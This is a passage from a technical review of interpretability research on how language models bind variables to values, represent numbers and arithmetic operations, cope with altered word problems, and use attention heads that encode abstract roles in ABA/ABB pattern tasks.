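In Gemma-2-2B with twenty groups, the place almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the answers that no mechanism predicted came from groups close to the indicated place, so the model had an approximate location but not an exact one. Linear probes could likewise identify the first and last groups from the activations, but the middle groups overlapped, and more so in longer lists. This would be expected if the IDs of neighbouring pairs are too similar to tell apart. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler to the length of the longest, the results changed only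 slightly, so the main cause is the number of groups rather than the number of tokens.

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms make up for this imprecision, and which one the model uses depends on what the question asks for. In "a = 7", the model can copy the letter forward to the 7 but not the 7 back to the letter, so the lexical mechanism can answer "What is a?" but not "Which variable equals 7?" For the second question, the model can use the reflexive mechanism, which stores a pointer at the 7 that leads back to the letter. The model copies this pointer to the 7 in the question and uses it at the last token to find the letter. In experiments, which fit this explanation, the model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism for questions about the last item of a group, on the reflexive one for questions about the first item, and on both for questions about a middle item.

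The patch might simply paste in the finished answer, which would also explain the reflexive result. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer did not occur in the original, as if it had said a = 8. If the patch pasted in the answer, the model would still output 8. The model did not give the new answer when they patched at the usual layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. So up to the usual layer, the activation contained a pointer, and the pointer's target was missing from the original prompt.

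### Names on the value tokens

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested whether the tokens in the list carry the names bound to them. In the running example, their test would take the activations at the 7 and the 3 in "b = 7 and a = 3" and put them into "a = 7 and b = 3". Both texts have the same numbers in the same order and differ only in the letters bound to them. If the model uses a copied letter to find the value, it should now answer 3 for a. With objects and lettered boxes in Gemma-2-2B, this exchange changed the answers about as often as the lexical mechanism did in the last-token experiment, which is strong evidence that the model also binds by name.

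Another experiment by Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggests how to reconcile this with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that an attribute still works after the researchers import it from a text about other people. When the patched activation referred to a name that wasn't in the original prompt, the model relied only on position in the list. Position is reliable in a list of two pairs, so importing a name from another text causes no visible errors. Feng and Steinhardt's result therefore shows that a tag based on order is sufficient in a short list, but it doesn't rule out that the model also copies names.

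### How much each mechanism contributes

To measure the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula that gives a score to the candidate answer in each group $i$:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\!\left(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ changes along the list. The other two terms each add a fixed amount to a single group. The researchers fitted the weights to Gemma-2-2B's average predictions on prompts about musicians. The prompts covered all 8,000 combinations of the three indices, and the researchers held some back for testing.

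On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the formula scored 0.95. A version that put all the probability on the indicated place scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). Removing the positional term lowered the score to 0.67. Removing the lexical term barely changed the score when the question asked for the first item of a group, but lowered it to 0.75 when the question asked for the last item, as a question about the value of the variable a would.

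The same pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, one about boxes and one about music. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also ran all ten tasks on two of the smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and got consistent results. The mixture of mechanisms changes with the text. When they put up to 500 tokens of filler between groups in a test on Gemma-2-2B, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional signal became even less precise for groups early in the list.

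### Variables or pointers

The positional mechanism works like the label "second variable in the list", which is separate from both the variable's value and its name. Renaming every a to k would leave the label unchanged, as it should for a symbol whose spelling doesn't matter. But the same variable gets a different label if it first appears later in the text, and the label becomes unreliable when there are many variables.

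The lexical mechanism is closer to a variable in the ordinary sense. The model uses the name to find the value, and replacing the 7 with another number doesn't change the name. But the mechanism may only match two occurrences of a word. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' prompts, every item in a list was different, so the results don't show what happens when two problems in one text both use a variable called *a*. A model that only matched spelling would find two values and need another cue, perhaps position, to choose between them.

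The reflexive mechanism doesn't separate a variable from its value. If the answer is a number, the pointer already identifies that number. If the answer is the variable that equals 7, the pointer identifies that variable, but the model has to reach it through the value.

For this reason, grouping the lexical and reflexive mechanisms together isn't ideal for studying variables. A later paper, *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), uses the same patching test to study how a model's method of encoding positions affects retrieval. It counts both mechanisms as "semantic" and compares them with the positional one. A high semantic share could then mean either that the model finds values by variable name or that it points directly at the values. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) keeps all three mechanisms separate in its review of binding. Neither paper disputes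 that models use more than one mechanism.

Several of these studies use letters, but rarely in the role they have in algebra. In Dai and colleagues' task, letters name boxes that contain objects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also use lettered boxes, but the object is often the cue and the letter the answer. Another of their tasks defines Python variables a and b, but each holds a person's name and a country, and the question can mention both the variable and the name, which gives the model two cues. Davies and colleagues used letters with numbers but did not exchange them. None of these studies swapped the marks on two numbers and then asked for one of the letters. Such an experiment should include long lists of variables and at least one letter that the text uses twice. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses a sensible baseline for scoring such lists. For eight pairs with answers drawn from a pool of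 25, it compares accuracy with 12.5% rather than 4%, because a model that can recall which answers were listed but not how they were paired would be right one time in eight.

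## Separating the operation from the numbers in word problems

Once a model has found that a is 7 and b is 3, it still has to choose an operation and carry it out. School word problems are useful for studying this choice because the story conveys the operation ("buys", "gives away") without a plus or minus sign. Researchers can also replace the numbers with letters and check whether the model still represents the same operation. Letters can't fully substitute for numbers, though, because models have a special code for numbers.

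### How models represent numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied addition in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the activations of one of them, GPT-J, for every whole number from 0 to 360, then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into repeating components. The strongest short components repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A period of 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a period of 10 tracks the last digit. For numbers up to 99, the activations also varied along a roughly straight line from small to large. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 and modelled the activation for a number $n$ as

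$$h_n = C\left[\,n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\,\right]^\top \quad\text{for } T=2, 5, 10, 100,$$

which has nine entries in the brackets, one for $n$ and two for each period. The matrix $C$ places them in the residual stream. With a single period, the numbers would lie on a helix, since two entries go round a circle while the third keeps rising. With four periods, the researchers call the shape a generalised helix.

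To test the formula, they changed the first number in a sum and then patched in the activation for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer (the model's raw score for it) by 8.34. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine directions from principal component analysis. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

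Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a method known as the Clock algorithm. Each period works like a clock face on which the number $n$ has the angle $360^\circ\times n/T$, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 7 + 3:

| Period | Angle of 7 | Angle of 3 | Sum | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | Even |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
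| 10 | 252° | 108° | 0° | Ends in 0 |
| 100 | 25.2° | 10.8° | 36° | 10, if it is below 100 |

In GPT-J, attention heads bring both helices to the last token, MLPs in layers 14–18 build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The researchers couldn't isolate the step that adds the angles, so that part remains a hypothesis.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe how a model does arithmetic neuron by neuron, mainly in Llama3-8B. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Another responds to an even first number. Many weak rules like these, which the researchers call a "bag of heuristics", add up to the right answer, so no single neuron has to pick out 158. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough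 to reproduce most of the model's performance, and 91% of them fitted at least one type of rule. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems.

The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that detects even results could be reading the clock with period 2. Nikankin and colleagues regard the Fourier components as only part of the mechanism. In both accounts, the model needs a particular number. Unlike 7, which is odd and has a position on the line from 0 to 99, an unassigned x has no parity or position, so it has no angle to add. Likewise, a neuron that detects results between 150 and 180 can't respond to x − y, because the expression has no numerical result.

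The token 7 stands for the same number in nearly every text, so a model can build the helix that represents 7 from the token's embedding in its first layers. The value of x depends on the text. If the text sets x = 7, the model can fetch the representation of 7 from the earlier token. If the text sets no value, the model has to represent "x − y" in some other way, as do small transformers trained on algebra whose letters have no fixed values.

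One of Kantamneni and Tegmark's tasks includes a letter: "If x − 7 = 0, what is x?", with various numbers in place of 7. But the equation fixes the value of x, and the researchers patched the number, not the letter. Patching in the helix raised the right answer's logit by 4.56, slightly less than patching in the principal components (4.77) and much less than patching in the full activation (6.70). The model therefore seems to use some information about the number that the helix leaves out.

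### Writing the formula and calculating the answer

To solve a word problem, a model has to work out which calculation the problem requires and then carry it out. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, by Ziling Cheng and colleagues, tests these two skills separately. CoT stands for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers tested Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K, a popular set of school math problems that take two to eight steps. They used four versions of each problem. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points the models gained from chain of thought, averaged over Llama-3 8B and the three largest Qwen models.

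| Version | Example question | Correct answer | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 | 62.8 |
| Calculation only | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 | 58.7 |
| Formula with numbers | Same as the original | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 |
| Formula with letters | Weng earns x dollars an hour and works for y minutes. How much does she earn? | x × (y/60) | 6.7 |

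Without step-by-step reasoning, the models made fewer mistakes when writing formulas than when calculating, even when the question gave them the calculation. Reasoning helped mostly with the calculation. A model that fails the original version may therefore have understood the problem but been unable to do several steps of arithmetic at once. On SVAMP, a set of one-step problems, the small Llama models did better at calculating than at writing formulas, so the finding depends on the length of the calculation.

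The models still made many mistakes when writing formulas with letters. Without step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3 8B got 45.7% right and Qwen2.5 32B got 76.8%. Reasoning raised Llama's score to only 56.7%. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, graded the formulas and agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 120. Some scores may therefore be wrong, but far too few to explain Llama's low score.

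A model may also not need to master the formula before it can find the number. Reasoning raised Llama-3 8B's score on the original version by 64.8 points, so its accuracy there must have been at least 64.8%, compared with 56.7% on formulas with letters. It must therefore have solved some problems without being able to write the general formula for them. It may have seen some of the original questions in training, as the researchers also suggest, or it may find it easier to solve a problem one step at a time than to put the whole solution into one expression. Letters may also be harder for the model than numbers, and only this explanation would mean that it has trouble with variables as such.

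The successes are evidence that these models can work with variables that have no values, at least in what they write. When a model answers x × (y/60), it has chosen an operation for quantities it can't calculate with. Changing the order or the choice of letters lowered accuracy only slightly, so memorised formulas in x and y can't explain most of the correct answers. But the letters appear in the story where the numbers would, so a model could recognise the kind of story, choose a pattern such as "first quantity times second quantity over 60", and copy in whatever tokens it finds there.

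### Three stages in Llama-3 8B

Cheng and colleagues then looked inside the models as they answered without writing any steps. They used much simpler problems with one or two operations and numbers up to 50, generated from 1,200 templates. To see what information was present at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, they projected the activations at each layer onto the model's vocabulary. This gives a score for words such as "add" and for each number, as if the model had to answer at that layer.

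To find out which layers matter, they patched activations between pairs of problems. Some pairs had the same numbers and different operations. For example, a person with 5 apples buys 3 in one problem and eats 3 in the other, so the answers are 8 and 2. Other pairs had the same operation and different numbers. The results suggest that Llama-3 8B works in three stages:

1. In layers 13–14, attention brings the operation to the last token.
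2. In layers 15–16, attention brings the numbers.
3. From layer 18, MLPs calculate the answer.

In another experiment, the researchers tested the order of these stages by copying the last token's activation from a problem that requires 5 + 3 into one that requires 11 − 7, one layer at a time.

| Layer of the patch | What the imported activation should contain | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
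| 13–14 | Addition, but no numbers | 18 becomes more likely (11 + 7) |
| 15–16 | Addition and the numbers 5 and 3 | 8 becomes more likely, and 18 less likely |
| 18 | Addition, both numbers and their sum | 8 becomes almost certain |

Getting 18 requires the operation from one problem and the numbers from the other. Neither problem has 18 as its answer, so the patch can't have copied a finished answer.

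The researchers also examined two Qwen models, which go through the same stages in later layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the operation arrives in layers 18–20 and the calculation starts around layers 22–23. In the 14B model, the operation arrives in layers 29–32 and the calculation starts at layer 36. The account of Llama-3 8B covers only one-operation problems, because the model solved just 16.5% of two-operation problems.

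### From "x − y" to 5 − 3

In the experiment most directly relevant to variables, the copied activation comes from a problem without numbers. For example, the first problem might be "Emma has x apples. She gives away y apples. How many apples does Emma have now?" The correct answer is x − y, so the model is about to write "x". The second problem might be "Emma has 5 apples. She gets 3 more apples. How many apples does Emma have now?", and the correct answer is 8. The researchers copy the last token's activation at one layer from the first problem into the second and let the model continue.

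Patching at layer 13 makes the answer 2 more likely and 8 less likely. The effect is strongest at layer 15, where 2 overtakes 8. The layers after the patch have evidently taken subtraction from the problem in which Emma gives away apples and applied it to the 5 and 3 from the other problem. Patching beyond layer 15 makes 2 less likely again, as expected, because by then the imported activation mostly serves to produce the output "x".

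The effect was nearly the same when the two problems came from unrelated templates as when they differed only in the operation. Multiplication and division also carried over from problems with letters to addition problems with numbers. The model therefore represents the operation in a way that doesn't depend on the story or on whether the quantities are letters or numbers. It does so even when the next token is just "x", which doesn't reveal the operation.

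However, this doesn't show that the model represents x. The imported activation might contain only "subtract". The later layers would still take 5 and 3 from the text and produce the answer 2, whether or not the activation also contained information about x.

The experiment also does not show that the activation records which quantity to subtract from which. The second problem mentions 5 before 3, so a model that receives only "subtract" could take the numbers in the order they appear. Reversing the letters in the source problem would test this, as in "Emma gives away x of her y apples. How many does she have left?", where the answer is y − x. If the activation contains only the operation, the patched model should still favour 2. If it contains "second minus first", the model should calculate 3 − 5 and begin its answer with a minus sign.

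To test for a representation of x itself, researchers would have to change something about x and leave the operation alone. For example, they could swap whatever inside the model marks x as the starting amount and y as the amount Emma gives away. If the model uses those marks, it should write y − x, even though the text and the operation haven't changed.

The patching result supports part of the claim that models compute with variables without using their values, since the operation is available before any numbers are. It doesn't show that the model keeps x distinct from y or binds either to anything. It also can't show that the model distinguishes letters from numbers, because this representation of the operation works the same way for both.

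In arithmetic with assigned letters, Davies and colleagues identified parts of LLaMA-13B that carry the value of x regardless of the operation. This complements the finding by Cheng and colleagues that some activations carry the operation independently of the values. The two studies used different models and different kinds of prompts, so they don't show that a single model does both, although that would be plausible.

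### When the numbers change

If a model represents the operation separately from the numbers, it should solve a problem about as well with one set of numbers as with another. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) found that many models did not. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. The benchmark is called "symbolic" because the templates contain variables, but the models received only ordinary problems with the numbers filled in.

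Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, which wrote out their steps after seeing eight worked examples. Changing only the names in the problems had a fairly small effect, while changing the numbers lowered accuracy more and made it less stable. Gemma2-9B's accuracy differed by more than 12 percentage points between its best and worst sets of 100 altered questions, although every set required the same reasoning. For other models, including Llama3-8b and GPT-4o, the average drop in accuracy from the original questions was negligible. The researchers suggest that the models match problems to patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally, and that some had probably seen the original questions.

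Cheng and colleagues argue that results like those of GSM-Symbolic may come mainly from arithmetic errors. Suppose a problem requires 58 − 44, which is 14. A model that chooses the wrong operation might answer 102, one that swaps the numbers might answer −14, and one that makes an arithmetic error might answer 16. All three count as failures, but only the first two reflect a poor understanding of the problem.

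Their own results support this argument only indirectly. They found that calculation was the main obstacle when models had to answer immediately, but the models in GSM-Symbolic wrote out their steps, which helps most with calculation. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also chosen new numbers close to the original ranges and concluded that these were within the models' arithmetic ability.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the original models and analyzed the results with a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change in accuracy on the new versions. The other 12 may still have been affected, because a test with only 100 original questions could have missed a real drop of a few points.

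They also found that the numbers in the new versions tended to be larger than in the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. To measure how much this mattered, they added up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

$$\gamma=\sum_n \log_{10} n .$$

For the question about Weng, $\gamma$ is about 2.8 with the numbers 12 and 50, and would be about 4.8 with 125 and 480. When the statistical model included $\gamma$, the change in accuracy was no longer significant in four of the eight language models. For these four, the larger numbers explain at least part of the original result.

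Długosz and colleagues then changed the worked examples to see what helped each model. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the drop disappeared when the model wrote Python code and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that arithmetic was the problem. For gemma-2b, the drop remained after a simple rewording but disappeared when the examples first listed all the given quantities under a heading. The researchers think this suggests that the model has trouble binding values to what those values describe. That's plausible, since a list would make the bindings easier to look up, but the list also changes the format of the whole answer. They note that only experiments on the models' internals could confirm the explanation. For two other models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from training.

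All of these models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about current models. There is some newer evidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the numbers. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that a later group of models all lost accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, but that benchmark's main set changes names and numbers together, so either could have caused the drop. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 questions and applies seven kinds of change at increasing strengths. The stronger models were largely robust to changes in format and wording, and only GPT-4o mini collapsed when the researchers added distracting context. However, a model can be robust to new wording and still make more mistakes with new numbers.

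### The same neurons for digits, stories and code

A model that extracts the operation and the numbers from a word problem could pass them to the same neurons it uses for a sum written in digits. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama-3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They wrote each calculation as a sum in digits, a word problem and Python code. They call the first format "symbolic", but it contains digits and operator signs rather than letters, and all three formats give the model numbers to calculate with.

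Accuracy varied widely by format. On multiplication, Llama-3-8B solved 75.4% of problems written in digits, 96.9% of those written in code and 65.3% of word problems. To see whether the model uses different neurons for different formats, the researchers ranked neurons in the later layers by how much patching each one at the last token affected the answer. They did this separately for each format and operation, using only problems the model had solved, and kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats.

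They then tested these shared neurons in two ways. In the *keep-only* test, they replaced the activation of every other MLP neuron in the later layers with its average over many problems. In the *knockout* test, they did the same to the shared neurons and left the others alone. They measured the result as

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{s_{\text{test}}-s_{\text{off}}}{s_{\text{full}}-s_{\text{off}}},$$

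where $s$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. The subscript "full" refers to the intact model, and "off" to a model with all attention heads and MLP neurons set to their averages. A score of 1 means that nothing was lost.

In the keep-only test, the model got almost the full score on addition and subtraction when the researchers drew the shared neurons from roughly the top 100 to 500 in each layer. It needed more neurons to score well on multiplication and division. In the knockout test, removing the shared neurons quickly lowered the score, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. So the model does much of its calculation in the later layers with the same neurons, whether the problem comes in digits, words or code. Both tests left the attention heads and the earlier layers intact, so they don't show that the model reads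 the three formats in the same way.

Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that the model got right in another format but wrong in digits, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. They conclude that the model mostly fails in one format because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses different neurons. But the two runs have the same correct answer, and these neurons help produce it, so copying their activations may come close to inserting the answer itself. Copying random neurons corrected almost nothing, but this doesn't rule out the problem, since random neurons wouldn't contain the answer.

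The researchers also classified the shared neurons by the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues had described. On average, only 31% had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, although the sets overlapped far more than they would by chance.

These results fit well with the stages Cheng and colleagues found. In Llama-3-8B, layer 19 was the first layer where a linear probe could read the answer with more than 50% accuracy in all three formats, just after the layer where Cheng and colleagues saw the calculation begin. If the earlier layers deliver the operation and the numbers in a common form, the later neurons can process them the same way whether they came from a story or a program.

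Repeating the knockout test with letters could show whether the model needs the shared subtraction neurons for variables. Researchers could switch off these neurons and give the model the same story twice, once with 5 and 3 and once with x and y. If the model writes x − y without calculating with numbers internally, it should fail to answer 2 but still write the formula. If it fails at both, the neurons probably do more than arithmetic, or the model relies on numbers even when the text contains none.

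## Attention heads that encode abstract roles

In a word problem, familiar words such as "gives away" signal the operation, so a model may recognise it from many similar stories. The ABA/ABB task removes this help. The prompt contains groups of three arbitrary tokens. In the ABA pattern the third token repeats the first, and in the ABB pattern it repeats the second. The last group is incomplete, and the model has to finish it. For example, after

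"iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe"

the right answer is "ks", because the first two groups follow the ABA pattern. The tokens mean nothing together and no token appears in two groups, so the model can't use anything it knows about them. In 1999, Gary Marcus and his colleagues used patterns of this kind to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules over variables.

Researchers use the letters A and B, which don't appear in the prompt, to name two roles. In successive groups, iac, ptest and ks fill role A, so A is somewhat like a variable that gets a new value in every group, although the values are tokens and not numbers.

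### Three kinds of head

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-3.1 70B solved 95% of these problems after two complete groups. They propose that the model solves them in three stages, each with its own attention heads.

1. *Symbol abstraction heads* work in the early layers, at the last token of each complete group. At the second "iac", such a head compares the token with the earlier ones and finds a match in first place. It then copies back the place and leaves the token behind. The mark "same as the first" is what the researchers call A, and the second "ptest" gets the same mark.
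2. *Symbolic induction heads* work in the middle layers, at the end of the prompt. They look back at the last token of each complete group, find an A there both times, and predict that the next token will also be an A.
3. *Retrieval heads* work in the later layers, also at the end of the prompt. They look for the token in the unfinished group that plays the role A, which is "ks", and copy it into the output.

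Under the ABB pattern, the abstraction heads would mark the last tokens with B, and the retrieval heads would fetch "ixe". An ordinary induction head can't solve the task because it copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and "ixe" hasn't occurred before. The heads that matter most in the second stage are mostly different from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, the scores for the second stage and for ordinary induction had a correlation of only 0.11.

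The third stage works only if something links the role A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume that the model does this by adding a vector to the token, as with binding IDs, but they didn't test that assumption.

### Changing the role without changing the token

To find the heads, Yang and colleagues needed to separate the role of a token from the token itself. They wrote pairs of prompts in which the last token of each complete group is the same but plays a different role:

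| Prompt | Text | Role of the last token in each group | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe | A | ks |
| Source of the patch | ilege iac iac / yi ptest ptest / ixe ks | B | ks |
| Original after the patch | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe | B, if the patch works | ixe |

The researchers copied the activations at the last "iac" and the last "ptest" in the second prompt to the same tokens in the original prompt. If these activations encode only the tokens, the patch should change nothing. If they also encode the tokens' roles, the model should treat the groups as ABB and favour "ixe". The answer to both unpatched prompts is "ks", so the patch can't have simply copied the answer "ixe" from the second prompt.

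The researchers measured the effect by how far the patch moved the model's preference from the old answer $y$ to the expected new answer $y^*$:

$$s=\big(f_{\text{patched}}(y^*)-f_{\text{patched}}(y)\big)-\big(f_{\text{original}}(y^*)-f_{\text{original}}(y)\big),$$

where $f$ gives the logit of an answer. Suppose the model gives "ks" a logit of 12 and "ixe" a logit of 9, and the patch changes these to 11 and 10. The score is then −1 − (−3) = 2, although the model still answers "ks". A positive score therefore shows that a head pushes the answer in the expected direction, but not that it determines the answer.

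Patching at the last token of each complete group had its effect in the early layers, where the abstraction heads should be. Patching at the end of the prompt had its effect in the middle layers, where the symbolic induction heads should be. To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues used two ABA prompts that differed only in the order of the last two tokens, so that the answers were "ks" and "ixe". Patching between these prompts had an effect in later layers, again at the end of the prompt. This is weaker evidence than the other two results, because patching any head that carries the finished answer would have the same effect. However, these heads also attended to the first token of the unfinished group under ABA and the second under ABB, as retrieval heads should.

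In another test, the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads of each type. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they chose heads at random instead, they had to switch off almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same effect.

### How abstract the roles are

A head that encodes only roles would give nearly the same output for "iac" and "ptest" whenever both play role A. Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of each type of head across many prompts and calculated how well the similarities matched a prediction based on roles and one based on tokens.

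| Heads | Correlation with the role prediction | Correlation with the token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The pattern fits the proposal, since the first two types mostly reflect roles and the retrieval heads mostly reflect tokens. But the abstraction heads' outputs also preserve some information about which token is in the role. To check whether the outputs contain a part that doesn't depend on the token, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell A from B on one set of tokens and tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. The probe was right 98.6% of the time for the abstraction heads and 98.1% for the symbolic induction heads, which it could not have achieved by memorising tokens.

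The probe can't show whether the heads represent a token's role or the rule its group follows, though. The last token of a group plays the role A in every ABA group and the role B in every ABB group, so its role always matches the rule. At the end of the prompt, "the next token is an A" likewise always coincides with "apply the ABA rule". Another result of Yang and colleagues makes it plausible that the heads represent the rule. The symbolic induction heads are nearly the same heads that produce *function vectors*, activations that represent the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. The scores for the two had a correlation of 0.86. The heads may therefore carry an instruction such as "repeat the first token", much as the activations in the word problems may have carried "subtract" without any mark for x.

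The researchers also checked how the symbolic induction heads find the relevant tokens in earlier groups, using four-token patterns such as AABA and ABCB. The heads could select tokens that follow the same role, such as those after a B, or tokens in the same position in the group, such as those in fourth place. The heads' queries and keys fitted the position explanation better, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.73, against 0.33 and 0.29 for the preceding role. Position is a simpler cue than a sequence of abstract variables, and it would stop working if the groups varied in length.

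### Other models and other patterns

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching experiments on 12 more models from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. All except the GPT-2 models solved the task almost perfectly with ten complete groups and had heads of all three types in the expected order. The GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no significant abstraction heads. They are much older and smaller than most of the others and were trained on less text, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

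The same three stages appeared when Llama-3.1 70B continued letter strings, such as changing "w x y" to "w x z" given an example where "i j k" becomes "i j l". This task requires the model to move one step along the alphabet as well as copy a letter. As in the arithmetic experiments, MLPs had their main effect after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model retrieves the letter first and then applies the change.

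The heads overlapped only partly between tasks. For the three types of head, the correlations between scores on the ABA/ABB task and on letter strings were 0.20, 0.42 and 0.43. In a third task, on synonyms and antonyms, the symbolic induction heads that mattered more for one relation tended to matter less for the other (correlation −0.63). So the model seems to use similar steps for different patterns, but not the same set of heads for every role.

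### Training networks from scratch

Researchers can't use pretrained models to learn why these heads develop, because they can't easily vary the models' training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Melody Li and Taylor Webb, who also worked on the earlier study, trained networks only on the ABA/ABB task. Each prompt had one complete group and one unfinished group, such as "iac ilege iac ks ixe". Their standard network used the same 12-layer design as GPT-2 small.

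This network developed three symbol abstraction heads in an early layer, which attended to the same positions as the ones in Llama. But it didn't develop symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. It kept the two tokens of the unfinished group in separate subspaces at the last position, one for the role A and one for B. In the middle layers, it rotated these subspaces if the rule was ABA and left them unchanged if the rule was ABB, so that the correct token always ended up where the output layer reads. This resembles the tensor product operation that swaps the values of a and b, whatever they are, except that the network performs it only under the ABA rule.

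Probes provide some of the evidence for the rotation. Li and Webb fixed the two tokens of the unfinished group and varied their order. On ABA prompts, the first token is the right answer, so a probe for whether a given token is right can succeed by detecting whether it comes first. They then applied the same probe to ABB prompts, where the second token is right. The probe still detected which token came first in the first five layers, but in the last five it detected which token was right. The representation therefore changed from the token's role in the early layers to the answer in the later ones.

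Li and Webb suggest that a network may need training on more rules, with more uncertainty about which rule applies, before it develops the other two types of head. Their results are therefore evidence about how networks learn to mark roles, but not about everything that happens in a large model.

### The flip rate

To measure how far a network relies on abstract roles, Li and Webb averaged its activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. The averages, $\hat e_A$ and $\hat e_B$, differ only in what depends on the rule. On a new ABA prompt, they then changed the third token's activation $z$ in every layer $\ell$:

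$$z_\ell\leftarrow z_\ell-\hat e_{A,\ell}+\hat e_{B,\ell}.$$

The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the network then gives exactly the answer the opposite rule requires. The prompt "iac ilege iac ks ixe" counts only if the answer changes from "ks" to "ixe". Unlike the score in the Llama experiments, the flip rate counts only changed answers. A high rate means one vector, estimated from other tokens, can change the role of any token.

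The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

| What the researchers varied | Less varied | More varied |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Share of tokens that always played the same role | Near 0% with all of them | 98% with none |
| Number of different tokens | 0% with 50, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 |
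| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

The networks trained on few prompts did badly on new prompts, so they had failed to learn the task. In the more informative second row, Li and Webb varied how strongly tokens were tied to roles. At full bias, half the vocabulary appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so a network could solve every training prompt by learning which tokens belong to which half. Ordinary accuracy stayed near the maximum at every level of bias, so readers could not tell from these scores that the network's method had changed.

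Li and Webb exposed the difference by testing networks with the assignments reversed, so that the A tokens played B and vice versa. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained without bias still did well, while networks trained at full bias failed. With a larger vocabulary, networks passed the reversed test at every level of bias, perhaps because comparing two tokens is easier than memorising the roles of thousands. The flip rates for biased networks are harder to interpret, because Li and Webb measured them on reversed prompts, where a network that relies on the tokens may give the wrong answer before anyone changes its activations.

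The comparison between two and ten rules also changes the pattern length. The two rules were ABA and ABB, while the ten were five-token patterns such as ABCBA and AABBA. The longer patterns may have helped, as well as the greater number of rules.

### A delay rather than a limit

Small vocabularies delayed the development of abstract roles but did not prevent it. Li and Webb recorded the flip rates for these vocabularies when accuracy first reached 95%, and the rates rose sharply with further training. With 50 tokens, the standard network took about 6.5 times as many steps to develop a usable role vector as to solve the task.

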